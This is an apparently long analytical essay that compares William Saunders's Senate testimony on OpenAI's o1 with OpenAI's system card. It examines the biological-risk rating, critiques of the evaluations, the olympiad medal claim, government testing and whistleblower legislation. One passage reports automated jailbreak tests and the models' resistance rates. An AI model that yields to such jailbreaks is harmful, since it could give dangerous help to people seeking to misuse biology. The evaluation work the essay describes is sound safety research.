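OpenAI could have given the post-mitigation models a lower rating. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI expected safeguards to usually reduce the overall risk, and the sample scorecard showed persuasion falling from Medium to Low after mitigation. The o1 tests offered some grounds for a similar reduction in biological risk. The post-mitigation models refused to answer questions about certain stages so consistently that OpenAI did not publish overall win rates for them in the expert comparison.

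The only reason OpenAI gave for the Safety Advisory Group keeping the rating at Medium was caution. The multiple-choice results also give some support to that decision, because safety training changed o1-preview's scores by no more than three percentage points on any of the three tests. This suggests that the model kept nearly all of the knowledge they measure.

Outside scientists also found that o1 refused some potentially dangerous requests inconsistently. Other testers used automated jailbreaks on requests that the models had originally refused. OpenAI reported that o1-preview resisted these attempts 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%. The tests covered many kinds of harmful request, so the figures do not measure how easily someone could get biological help specifically. OpenAI did not cite them as a reason for the rating, but they make it hard to argue that refusals alone had reduced the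 risk to Low.

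## Comparing the testimony with the system card

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told the senators about o1 and biological weapons in 30 words. OpenAI had summarised the same finding in about 70 words in the system card. The two passages share so much wording that Saunders almost certainly worked from OpenAI's text or from an article that quoted it. Most of the differences between them are omissions by Saunders.

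### The two passages side by side

| OpenAI's summary | Saunders's sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "Our evaluations found" | No source given | Dropped |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | "OpenAI's new AI system" | Kept, as one system |
| "can help experts" | "capable of helping experts" | Kept |
| "operational planning" | "planning" | Kept, without "operational" |
| "a known biological threat" | "a known biological threat" | Kept |
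| Meets the Medium threshold | Nothing | Dropped |
| The risk "is limited", because these experts already know a great deal | Nothing | Dropped |
| May be "a leading indicator of future developments" | "steps towards biological weapons risk" | Reworded |
| Does not enable non-experts to create a threat | Nothing | Dropped |
| Nothing | "the first system" | Added |

Saunders kept the three words that most limit the system card's finding. "Experts" excludes beginners, "planning" excludes laboratory work, and "known" excludes new kinds of threat. If he had dropped "experts" or "known", he could have been describing a model in OpenAI's High category, which the company could not release unless safeguards lowered the rating.

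The system card has no exact counterpart to Saunders's phrase "steps towards biological weapons risk". The closest passage is a sentence in which OpenAI calls the risk limited, then adds that the capability may point to future developments. Saunders conveyed the warning but left out OpenAI's judgment that the risk was limited. However, he spoke only of steps towards a risk, which is milder than OpenAI's statement that the models already met its threshold for medium risk.

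The three omissions from the summary are not equally serious. A senator who heard "Medium" without an explanation would not have known where it stood on OpenAI's scale, and the word might have alarmed some listeners and reassured others. Saunders had no obligation to repeat OpenAI's judgement that the risk "is limited", because he had come to argue that the public should not rely on the company's judgement.

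The statement about non-experts is different because listeners learn from it who could use the model's help. It was half of what OpenAI reported. Even if OpenAI lacked enough evidence for it, Saunders could have included it and then disputed it.

### Whether o1 was the first

Saunders called o1 the first system of its kind, a claim that is not in OpenAI's summary. The claim is well founded for OpenAI's own models, because the company had still rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats five weeks before it released o1.

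o1 was therefore the first model to cross a threshold that OpenAI had set, on a scale that was only nine months old. Earlier models could still have shown steps in the same direction. The o1 system card shows that GPT-4o's written answers had already roughly matched those of biology experts in OpenAI's comparisons. "Steps towards" is a natural description of a model that comes close to a threshold without crossing it.

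Saunders, however, said "the first system", without limiting the claim to OpenAI. The same subcommittee had heard very similar testimony 14 months earlier, on 25 July 2023, from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei said his company had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts how AI might contribute to the misuse of biology. He explained that some steps in producing a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, which helps to prevent attacks. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, he said that existing AI tools could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", and called this "the first nascent signs of danger".

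Nascent signs of danger seem little different from steps towards a risk. Amodei was also describing help with hard-to-find information, which overlaps with what OpenAI later tested in o1. If he was right, o1 was not the first system to show such steps.

Amodei separated the present from the future. He expected that within two to three years AI systems might be able to fill in all the missing pieces, so that many more people could carry out large-scale attacks, and he classed this as a medium-term risk. In her Reuters article *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, Bartz reported him as saying that AI was not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon. She quoted his finding about filling in steps but left out the words "incompletely and unreliably".

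Anthropic described the work in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after the 2023 hearing. The company had tested its models adversarially for dangerous capabilities in areas relevant to national security. According to Plushcap's summary of the post, the main result was that language models of the time could produce "sophisticated, accurate, useful, and detailed knowledge at an expert level". The summary also mentions training changes and output filters as ways to reduce the harm.

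In Saunders's defense, the two companies reported different kinds of evidence. In his opening statement, Amodei spoke of "today's AI tools" in general and gave no scores. OpenAI named two models, published most of its results and said that both models had reached a level it had defined in advance. Saunders may have meant that no developer had previously announced such a result. But that is a narrower claim than the one he made, and to establish it he would have needed to compare the published safety reports of every major developer, none of which he cited.

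Comparison would also have been difficult because companies set their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) described "early warning" signs of rapid progress and expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but said the company's models were still below the thresholds at which it would consider the risk substantial. Two companies could therefore see similar abilities in their models and reach different official conclusions, and the first company to announce that its model had crossed a threshold might simply have set a lower one.

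The evidence supports a narrower version of Saunders's claim, that o1 was the first OpenAI model the company reported as reaching Medium for biological risk. Amodei's testimony makes the broader version doubtful, even without a survey of other developers.

### Fair paraphrase or selective summary

There is a good case that Saunders's sentence is a fair paraphrase. The remark about o1 was one example in a short opening statement that had to cover AGI, security, the end of the Superalignment team, whistleblowers and regulation. He kept the limits on what the model could do, and an attentive listener could tell from the word "experts" that he was not describing a tool for beginners. He later described help for novices as something a more dangerous model might provide.

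Lack of time does not fully explain the omissions. Saunders could have said, "OpenAI has rated o1 a Medium risk because it can help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, though it does not enable non-experts to create one." That is 28 words, two fewer than he used. He might have needed another sentence to explain "Medium", but the part about non-experts needs no explanation.

Saunders also used more than twice as many words on o1's programming competition result as on its biological result. He attached the whole Right to Warn letter to his written statement, so he could have added a short note on the system card there without taking up hearing time.

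The missing statement about non-experts is more important because of what the senators had heard before. Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn attended both Amodei's hearing and Saunders's. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Blumenthal said at the earlier hearing that some witnesses expected the most severe biological dangers to appear within two years. Amodei had warned of AI allowing many more people to carry out attacks. A senator who remembered this might have taken Saunders to mean that the forecast was coming true early, but OpenAI had reported that o1 did not provide that kind of help.

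Hendrix's transcript doesn't show that any senator misunderstood Saunders in this way, since none of them returned to the subject. His wording and the setting made the misunderstanding possible. It would be unfair to infer that he intended it, because the words he kept make it less likely.

Saunders accurately described what OpenAI said o1 could do, but gave an incomplete account of the risk. His most misleading omission was the system card's statement about non-experts, and his use of "first" went beyond what he could support. The system card is the better source to cite for the finding. The testimony is evidence that a former employee considered the result important enough to mention to Congress.

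### What his time at OpenAI adds

Saunders had left OpenAI seven months before it released o1, and nothing in his statement or the transcript shows that he had inside knowledge of the model's tests. He described o1 as a system OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing. Every factual claim in his sentence on biological risk appears in the published summary, except the claim that o1 was the first.

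OpenAI said it evaluated the models throughout training and development, with a final round before release. Some early work could have overlapped with Saunders's last months at the company, and former colleagues could have told him about later results, but he did not say that either happened. His sentence therefore does not independently confirm OpenAI's finding, and he would have repeated any error in OpenAI's tests.

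Saunders spoke about o1's biological risk as an informed reader of OpenAI's public system card. This does not weaken his testimony about security and release dates at OpenAI, which came from his own experience. But a report that introduces the biological finding with "a former OpenAI researcher revealed" would mislead readers about its source.

### The olympiad gold medal

Saunders's other factual claim about o1 was that it had gone from "failing to qualify" for a computer science competition to winning a gold medal. He did not name the competition, but he evidently meant the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary school students. OpenAI had published a result from the 2024 olympiad on the day it released o1.

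OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports the result. OpenAI's system had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 solutions to each, under the same conditions as the human contestants. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile, which was too low for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* later reported that it had also narrowly missed a bronze.

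OpenAI reached a gold-medal score only after relaxing the limit on submissions:

| How OpenAI chose the submissions | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 156 on average |
| With its selection method | 50 | 213 |
| Without a selection method | 10,000 | 362.14 |

The limit matters because the system generated many candidate programs for each problem and had to choose which 50 to submit. It chose them using the olympiad's public test cases, tests that the model wrote itself and a scoring function trained to recognise good answers. This method added almost 60 points compared with choosing at random.

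The system could make 10,000 submissions per problem, 200 times the limit of 50 for human contestants, so it hardly needed to choose among its attempts. It could rely on the official scoring to identify the ones that worked. The result shows that the model's attempts included good solutions, but not that the system could have found them within the contest limit.

A second problem with the medal claim is that the model that competed was not one of those OpenAI had just released. It was a version of o1 that OpenAI had trained further to improve its programming. In OpenAI's simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, this model did better than 93% of human competitors, while o1 reached the 89th percentile, o1-preview the 62nd and GPT-4o the 11th.

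OpenAI based its biological rating on o1-preview and o1-mini, while the olympiad score came from a separate model with extra training. Saunders said "OpenAI's new system" when he described the olympiad medal and "OpenAI's new AI system" when he described the biological finding, so his audience would naturally have thought that one product had done both.

The source of "failing to qualify" is also unclear. OpenAI's announcement gives no olympiad score for an earlier model. GPT-4o would probably have done badly, judging by its Codeforces result, so the phrase may be Saunders's own inference. He may also have mixed up two competitions, since the announcement discusses qualification in mathematics. On an American mathematics exam, o1's best score was above the cutoff for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, while GPT-4o solved only 12% of the problems.

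Saunders's gold medal claim has a basis in the system card, where OpenAI described the score of 362.14 as above the gold threshold. But OpenAI stated in the same passage that this score required more submissions than the contest allows, and the claim is wrong without that condition. No OpenAI system had won a gold medal at the 2024 olympiad or earned one under contest rules. At the 2025 olympiad, an OpenAI system did achieve a gold-level score with the normal limit of 50 submissions, according to The Decoder. OpenAI used a group of general-purpose models for it and did not train one specially for the contest. Saunders was right about how quickly the technology was improving, but OpenAI had not yet achieved the result he described.

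Saunders's sentence on biological risk was more accurate than his claim about the medal. He shortened both public results and made them sound more impressive or more serious. He left out the condition on which the medal claim depended but kept the main conditions of the biological finding, so what he said about helping experts was still correct.

### How the press reported the finding

Some exaggerated accounts of o1's biological risk appeared before Saunders spoke. On 16 September, the day before the hearing, the Indian news site Firstpost published *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024). The headline added that the model "comes with 'medium risk'", so the article was about OpenAI's rating and cannot show how journalists understood the testimony.

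OpenAI reported that o1 could help an expert plan, but Firstpost's headline misrepresented this as a model that could make a weapon. The article itself is more accurate, saying that the models enable experts to develop biological weapons more effectively. It still leaves out that the help was with planning and concerned known threats, and it does not mention OpenAI's conclusion about non-experts. It also warns of dangerous uses "in the wrong hands", which a reader could take to mean anyone's hands.

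Firstpost included the Medium rating and the system card, both of which Saunders omitted. It called Medium the highest risk level OpenAI had ever given its technology. The o1 rating was new for biological risk, but GPT-4o had already received a borderline medium rating for persuasion, as Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* reported.

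The article also linked the rating to the debate over regulation. It reported that Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, saw these risks as a reason for urgent rules, and it mentioned SB 1047, a California bill. The finding was therefore already part of the public debate about AI law before Saunders brought it to the Senate. A politician who mentioned it later could have learned of it from the card or the press rather than from his testimony.

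The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* covered the hearing itself more carefully. It said that o1 could assist experts in planning the reproduction of a known biological threat, which keeps all three important limits. It left out the claim that o1 was the first such system. It linked the more general danger of AI helping to develop biological weapons to AGI, as Saunders had, but dropped his word "novel".

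The Decoder's article could still mislead readers because it reversed the order of Saunders's remarks. Saunders spoke about o1 first, then warned that developers might miss dangerous capabilities without rigorous testing. The Decoder quoted the warning first, then wrote that he had "cited an example" involving o1. A reader could think that OpenAI had missed this capability, when its own tests had found it. The article omits the system card and the rating, which would correct that impression.

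The Decoder was less careful with the olympiad claim. It quoted the claim of a gold medal without mentioning the 10,000 submissions, and introduced it as evidence of how well the "recently released o1 model" performed in competitions. Saunders had left it unclear which model he meant, but the article attributed the medal to the publicly available version, which had neither competed in the olympiad nor received the extra training.

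## Checking whether the rating was sound

OpenAI had good evidence that o1 could help experts plan, which is the finding Saunders repeated. He left out OpenAI's statement that o1 did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat. That statement is harder to defend, and the choice of Medium over High depended largely on it.

### Righetti's rule

Luca Righetti, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, critiqued the statement about non-experts on the blog Planned Obsolescence in autumn 2024. He pointed out that OpenAI had released o1-preview before finishing its planned laboratory study and had shared no early results from it. That left three multiple-choice tests as proxies for how well the model could help with laboratory work: ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and Gryphon Scientific's tacit knowledge test. Righetti disclosed that his employer had funded ProtocolQA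 and Cloning Scenarios.

He argued that such a test can rule out help to novices only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails it.

A test gives good evidence that a model can't help a novice only if the test is easier than helping a novice and the model fails it. A model that fails at something easy will presumably fail at something harder of the same kind. If the test is harder than helping a novice, the model might fail it and still be able to help. If the model passes, the test hasn't ruled out that it can help a novice, but it hasn't shown that it can either, since a novice would need more from it than answers to questions.

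### ProtocolQA

Righetti thought ProtocolQA came fairly close to meeting the first condition. Its questions involve some of the tinkering that makes laboratory work difficult, but they cover basic protocols and are multiple choice. He judged that it tested the easier end of practical laboratory skill, so a clear failure by the model would have been solid evidence for OpenAI's statement.

o1-preview did not clearly fail. The final model scored 81%, while human experts with internet access had scored about 79% when the test's creators tried it on them. OpenAI reported the model's score but not the experts', so a reader of the system card could not see that the two were level. On 108 questions, a gap of two percentage points is about two questions, too few to show that the model was better than the experts.

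Righetti gave 74.5% as the score of a near-final version of o1-preview, but in OpenAI's chart that score belongs to the pre-mitigation research model. The near-final version scored 73.1%. This small mistake does not affect his argument, because 73.1% is still only about six points below the experts, which is not a clear failure.

He also noted that the experts could search the internet, but OpenAI did not say whether o1-preview could. A novice using the model with a browser might check its answers and do better than the model alone.

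### Tacit knowledge and cloning

The tacit knowledge test seemed harder than ProtocolQA, but Righetti could not tell how much harder because OpenAI and Gryphon had published no sample questions. He thought a clear failure could still be decent evidence. But it was hard to tell whether the 69% score was a failure, because OpenAI gave no score for human experts.

A perfect score may not have been possible. Righetti cited two well-known question sets with many faulty or disputed items. In one, only 74% of the questions had answers beyond dispute, and in the virology part of the other, only 43% were free of errors. If Gryphon's questions had similar faults, 69% might already have matched an expert's score. An average could also hide large differences between pathogens, and a model that was strong on one dangerous virus and weak on another would still be a serious concern.

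Cloning Scenarios was the only test with a clear gap between o1-preview and experts. The model scored 39.4%, about halfway between random guessing at 20% and the experts' 60%. The test's creators thought the experts could have scored higher with more effort.

Cloning Scenarios may not meet the first condition. Its questions can take an expert 10 minutes to an hour, and its creators meant it to show whether AI could assist professional biologists. Some biological threats might require simpler cloning than the test does, and some CBRN threats require none. A model could therefore fail the test and still be useful to a novice.

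The experts also had DNA software that o1-preview lacked, and they could divide a problem into smaller steps. Righetti suggested that a novice might do the same with the model's help. He cited OpenAI's earlier work on long written questions about biological threats, in which novices scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported a score near zero for GPT-4o answering by itself on what appeared to be the same kind of question. Righetti acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between. If it did not, the score a model gets by itself is a poor guide to what a person can do with it.

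Righetti found it suspicious that four of the five models had exactly the same score on Cloning Scenarios, which he said had 41 questions. OpenAI used 33, and a score of 39.4% is possible with 33 questions but not with 41. Identical scores are less surprising with so few questions.

### What the critique establishes

Righetti concluded that the published tests do not show whether OpenAI should have rated o1-preview High, and added, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either."

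He also gave OpenAI credit for defining its risk levels, running tests and raising the rating to Medium, and he said his analysis was possible only because its Preparedness team had published so much. Other companies disclosed much less about their methods, which made their safety claims harder to check. A developer that publishes few results gives critics less to find fault with, so a detailed critique of OpenAI's tests does not suggest that they were worse than its competitors'.

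OpenAI had more than multiple-choice scores to support its rating. It also pointed to the need for manual skill and had seen o1 fail most of its laboratory tasks. But neither point shows how much skill a novice could gain with o1's help.

Righetti treats expert scores as the pass mark, which is also open to question. A model can know less than an expert and still teach a beginner something useful, so scoring below experts might not count as a clear failure. This weakens OpenAI's position, because even the gap on Cloning Scenarios would then reveal little about novices.

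OpenAI also had reason to consider how the model might improve with use. Under its 2023 framework, either a test result or a forecast that a model would reach High before mitigation could trigger the restrictions. Righetti noted that OpenAI's report contained no such forecast. Anthropic had estimated a 30% chance that its Claude 3 model would trigger at least one of the company's tests within three months as people found better ways to use it.

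### Medium again in December 2024

OpenAI came closest to answering Righetti in its system card for the full o1, published that December. OpenAI rated the model Medium for CBRN and repeated its earlier statement about non-experts almost word for word. It also filled several of the gaps he had identified, but it may have planned these additions before he wrote, so they do not show that it was responding to him.

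OpenAI added expert scores for the tacit knowledge test and turned the 108 ProtocolQA questions into short-answer questions, which it considered harder and more realistic. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience answered these questions for comparison. OpenAI also added BioLP-Bench, a similar published test that Righetti had recommended. This time it tested the released version of o1-preview instead of the near-final one.

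| Test | Human experts | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Median 57%, consensus 80% | All above the median, none above the consensus |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | Median 42%, consensus 57% | All below both |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers | Average 38.4% | o1-preview 36%, o1 33–34% |

The tacit knowledge result partly supports Righetti. o1-preview had beaten the median expert, which nobody could have known from the September card. But GPT-4o had also beaten the median expert, and OpenAI rated it Low, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a model should be rated High.

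The short-answer version of ProtocolQA is better evidence for OpenAI's rating. o1-preview had matched the experts on the multiple-choice version, scoring 81%, but on the short-answer version it scored below 42%, the median for a new group of experts. The multiple-choice format had evidently helped it a great deal. BioLP-Bench is evidence against the rating, since o1-preview came within three percentage points of the experts.

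OpenAI also tested whether o1 could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, the other main route to a High rating. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tried 34 scenarios with a pre-mitigation version of the model. They rated 22 Medium and 12 Low. The model could summarise published work on new threats effectively, but the specialists found no significant help in designing feasible ones beyond what existing resources offered. None of the tests published in September had addressed this route so directly.

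The new evidence makes the Medium rating easier to defend, but OpenAI reported no test in which novices used o1 in a laboratory. It described its evaluations as a "lower bound for potential risks", because longer use or better prompting might reveal more than its testers found. That caveat is hard to reconcile with its unqualified statement that the models "do not enable non-experts".

OpenAI acted on the Medium rating, although its framework did not require it to. OpenAI described stronger CBRN safeguards, including removing sensitive material from the training data, adopting new refusal policies and monitoring users more closely. It said it wanted these in place before its models reached a High rating.

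### What the government institutes found

The American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested a version of the full o1 before its release in December. Senator Padilla had asked about the US institute's agreement with OpenAI at the hearing. According to the institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), the British institute chose not to publish its findings on o1's biological abilities, so the US institute's are the only published government findings on them from this exercise.

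The US institute used LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, and found o1 weaker than human experts on both in its main tests. The institute and OpenAI tested different models and scored them differently, which may explain why the ProtocolQA result seems to conflict with OpenAI's 81% for o1-preview. OpenAI took the majority answer from 32 attempts, which removes many occasional mistakes, while the institute's main results did not use a majority vote. The institute also gave the human experts some credit for questions they had skipped, as if they had guessed.

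The choice of method made a visible difference on Cloning Scenarios, the only one of the original three tests on which o1-preview had clearly fallen short. The institute gave o1 software for working with DNA sequences, as Righetti had suggested someone should, but the software alone barely helped. When the institute also took the most common answer from 20 attempts, o1 performed at about the level of human experts.

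That result shows that it was unsafe to treat a low score from one set-up as a limit on the technology. It does not show that o1-preview could have done the same in September, because the institute reported the result for the later model, and the test has only 33 questions. The institute remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities might translate into real-world risk. It recommended studies in which people carry out laboratory tasks with a model's help, the kind of evidence Righetti had found missing.

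### Deployment before rigor

Saunders did not direct his charge about deployment and promised release dates at o1, but the model's release provides some evidence on it.

The unfinished laboratory study is the best evidence in Saunders's favour. OpenAI knew that hands-on skill was central to its argument about novices, and it was still developing a way to measure that skill when it released the models. Its framework did not require it to wait, so the release did not breach its policy, but it stated a firm conclusion before it had the most relevant evidence.

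Outside testers also had little time. METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, received an early version of o1-preview from OpenAI on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It evaluated the models until 9 September, three days before the release, so it had about a week with the model closest to the one the public would use.

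METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do. Small changes to the surrounding software had improved their performance substantially, and many of their remaining failures looked fixable, so METR believed its results understated what the models could achieve. However, it was testing the models' ability to act autonomously, not their knowledge of biology. Its short access is therefore evidence about OpenAI's release schedule, but not directly about the Medium rating.

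Some evidence counts against the charge. Other outside testers had started in early August, and OpenAI's own tests found the biological capability before release. There is no evidence that a promised date cut short the biological tests of o1. A company can also release a product with gaps in its evidence for reasons other than a deadline.

A later case fits Saunders's description more closely. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked METR to review its tests for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI still adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR judged that it had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones.

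The evidence on o1 supports a narrower criticism than the one Saunders made of OpenAI in general. OpenAI deployed the models before it had properly tested its claim about novices, but the published record does not show that it did so to meet a deadline.

### From Medium to High

The Decoder reported that OpenAI removed the Medium level when it revised its framework in April 2025. A later model below High might have the abilities that led OpenAI to rate o1 Medium, or much weaker ones, so the absence of a Medium rating after that date does not mean that OpenAI had found less risk.

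The revision did not make the boundary of High easy to check. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, including which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it used a "holistic process" covering test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. It later added that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share or explain them. METR therefore could not say exactly where High began, even though it had privileged access under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

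METR described o3, a successor to o1, as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA might be especially important to whether OpenAI would rate a model High. METR presumably meant the short-answer version, since o1-preview had already matched experts on the original. If so, OpenAI was by then giving weight to a harder test than the one it had relied on in September 2024.

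In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected some successors of o3 to reach High (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI planned safeguards that included systems to detect and block suspicious biological requests, human review, suspension of abusive accounts and stronger security, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. Nine months earlier, Saunders had named theft and jailbreaking as problems that OpenAI would have to solve before it could handle a High model.

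In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It applied High safeguards as a precaution, without first establishing that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. With o1, OpenAI had lacked direct evidence about novices and concluded that the model did not enable them. The change does not prove that the o1 rating was wrong, because ChatGPT agent was a more capable system. But if OpenAI had applied the later standard of caution in September 2024, it would have had to explain why the uncertainty about o1 was small enough to ignore.

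### A laboratory trial with novices

Direct evidence about novices came in February 2026, though it did not concern o1. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Righetti, by then at METR, was one of the paper's senior authors.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI models and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models' safety classifiers were switched off. Participants received goals but no protocols, so they had to work out which materials and methods to use.

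Most of them were undergraduates, and half were studying biological sciences. OpenAI's definition of High refers to people with basic training, and they were similar to that group.

The five tasks together represented the main skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers' main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless test virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

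Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, but with only nine successes in total, they could not have reliably detected a moderate one. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models greatly reducing success or greatly increasing it. If the true rate with the internet alone were 6.6%, the limits of that interval would correspond to success rates of about 1.6% and 17% with models.

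The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest the models gave some help. In the model group, 68.8% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also progressed further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility that the models didn't help.

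The models were least reliable where the work required exact details. In the DNA assembly task, they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video, unlike text, can show how to handle cells. This supports OpenAI's argument that hands-on skill is a real barrier.

The trial also indirectly supports the Medium rating. Most of the models participants used were newer and generally more capable than o1-preview. If they gave novices only modest help in a laboratory, o1-preview probably gave no more. But OpenAI never set a numerical threshold for "meaningfully improved assistance", so nobody can say whether making success 1.4 times as likely would have been enough for a High rating.

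The set-up limits the comparison too. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of completing a whole project. This made the work easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing, but it removed the acquisition stage, where a model might help. That was one of the stages on which the o1 models had given good written answers in OpenAI's tests. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so a more skilled or determined user might have gained more.

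Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do, and models have improved since. In April 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had about a week to test an unreleased model with its biological content filter switched off. The model scored above every human expert on SecureBio's question-based tests, and its results on longer tasks were strong but less conclusive. Given the findings of the 2025 trial, such scores do not prove that a novice would succeed in a laboratory, but the small effect found in that trial may not hold for a model this much stronger.

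## Tracing the testimony into whistleblower protection bills

In his testimony, Saunders asked the Senate for legal protection for AI employees who raise concerns. Eight months later, six senators introduced a bill to provide it, including three who had spoken at his hearing. The order of events does not show that his testimony influenced the bill.

### A standard for claiming influence

Evidence that testimony influenced a bill comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

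1. The bill's text cites the testimony, usually in its findings, an opening section that explains why Congress thinks a law is needed.
2. A sponsor cites the testimony when explaining the bill, for example in a press release or a speech on the Senate floor.
3. A provision matches a request in the testimony, but neither the bill nor a sponsor cites it.
4. The bill came after the testimony.

A citation shows that someone responsible for the bill knew of the testimony and thought it relevant. The sponsor may still have decided on the bill's contents first and looked for supporting witnesses afterwards.

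Without a citation, a match between the testimony and a bill is not enough to show that the testimony influenced the bill. The witness and the drafter may both have taken the idea from an earlier source, several people may have made the same request, or the drafter may have copied wording from an older statute. A match is stronger evidence when the request was unusual, because fewer other sources could account for it.

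A bill's introduction date alone is even weaker evidence that Saunders's testimony influenced it. The date can rule out influence if the bill was introduced before he testified on 17 September 2024, but the drafters of a later bill may never have heard of him.

The standard can also miss testimony that influenced a bill without being cited. Senators and their staff do not list everything that shaped their thinking, and a bill without findings has no natural place to name a witness.

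### What Saunders asked for

In his prepared statement, Saunders wrote that if the senators wanted insiders to talk about problems in AI companies, they had to make it "safe and easy", with a clear point of contact and legal protections for employees. He explained both requests when Blumenthal later asked the witnesses about whistleblowers.

The contact point was meant to help employees who didn't know where in the government to take a concern. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders said it was very unclear which parts of the government had expertise in which issues. An employee would want to reach someone who understood the concern and had some ability to act on it.

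Saunders said legal protections for whistleblowers should cover suspected harms or risks to society as well as suspected violations of law. He had not made that distinction in his opening speech, but it appears in the Right to Warn letter attached to his written testimony.

Toner said it was very unclear whether existing whistleblower protections applied when a worrying practice broke no law. An employee would have to guess, for instance, whether the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would consider a concern enough of a financial issue to offer protection. Blumenthal added that a company's failure to develop safety features might be unethical and harmful without being illegal, so a strict reading of whistleblower laws might not cover someone who reported it.

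Mitchell similarly wanted an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical question before they took any risk. She had needed to teach herself when speaking out counted as whistleblowing and when it broke a confidentiality agreement. Toner, who spoke before Saunders, had already listed stronger whistleblower protections among her six policy proposals, so even a bill that cited the hearing might not have taken the idea from Saunders.

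TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* reported that Saunders had called for whistleblower protections, but left out his request for a contact point and the question of risks that don't involve breaking the law.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Saunders based his request on his experience of resigning from OpenAI. He told the senators that the company gave every departing employee a restrictive non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity in OpenAI, and those who signed had to keep the agreement secret. He said this had made him aware of the legal position of employees who want to talk about problems, but he did not say whether he had signed.

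The secrecy made the agreement more effective. If a former employee did not criticize OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether that person was satisfied with the company or had signed away the right to complain.

The best-known refusal came from Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter. He risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing to accept a lifelong agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage, but the law offered him little protection.

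Saunders's account describes the terms he faced in February 2024, not OpenAI's policy that September. The company had retreated from those terms before the hearing, but he did not mention this to the senators. The retreat does not undermine his case for a law, because it depended on press attention that an employee at a less famous company might not get.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

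Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the Senate on 15 May 2025. His original co-sponsors were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The bill went to the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. By May 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 also listed Democrat Elissa Slotkin as a sponsor.

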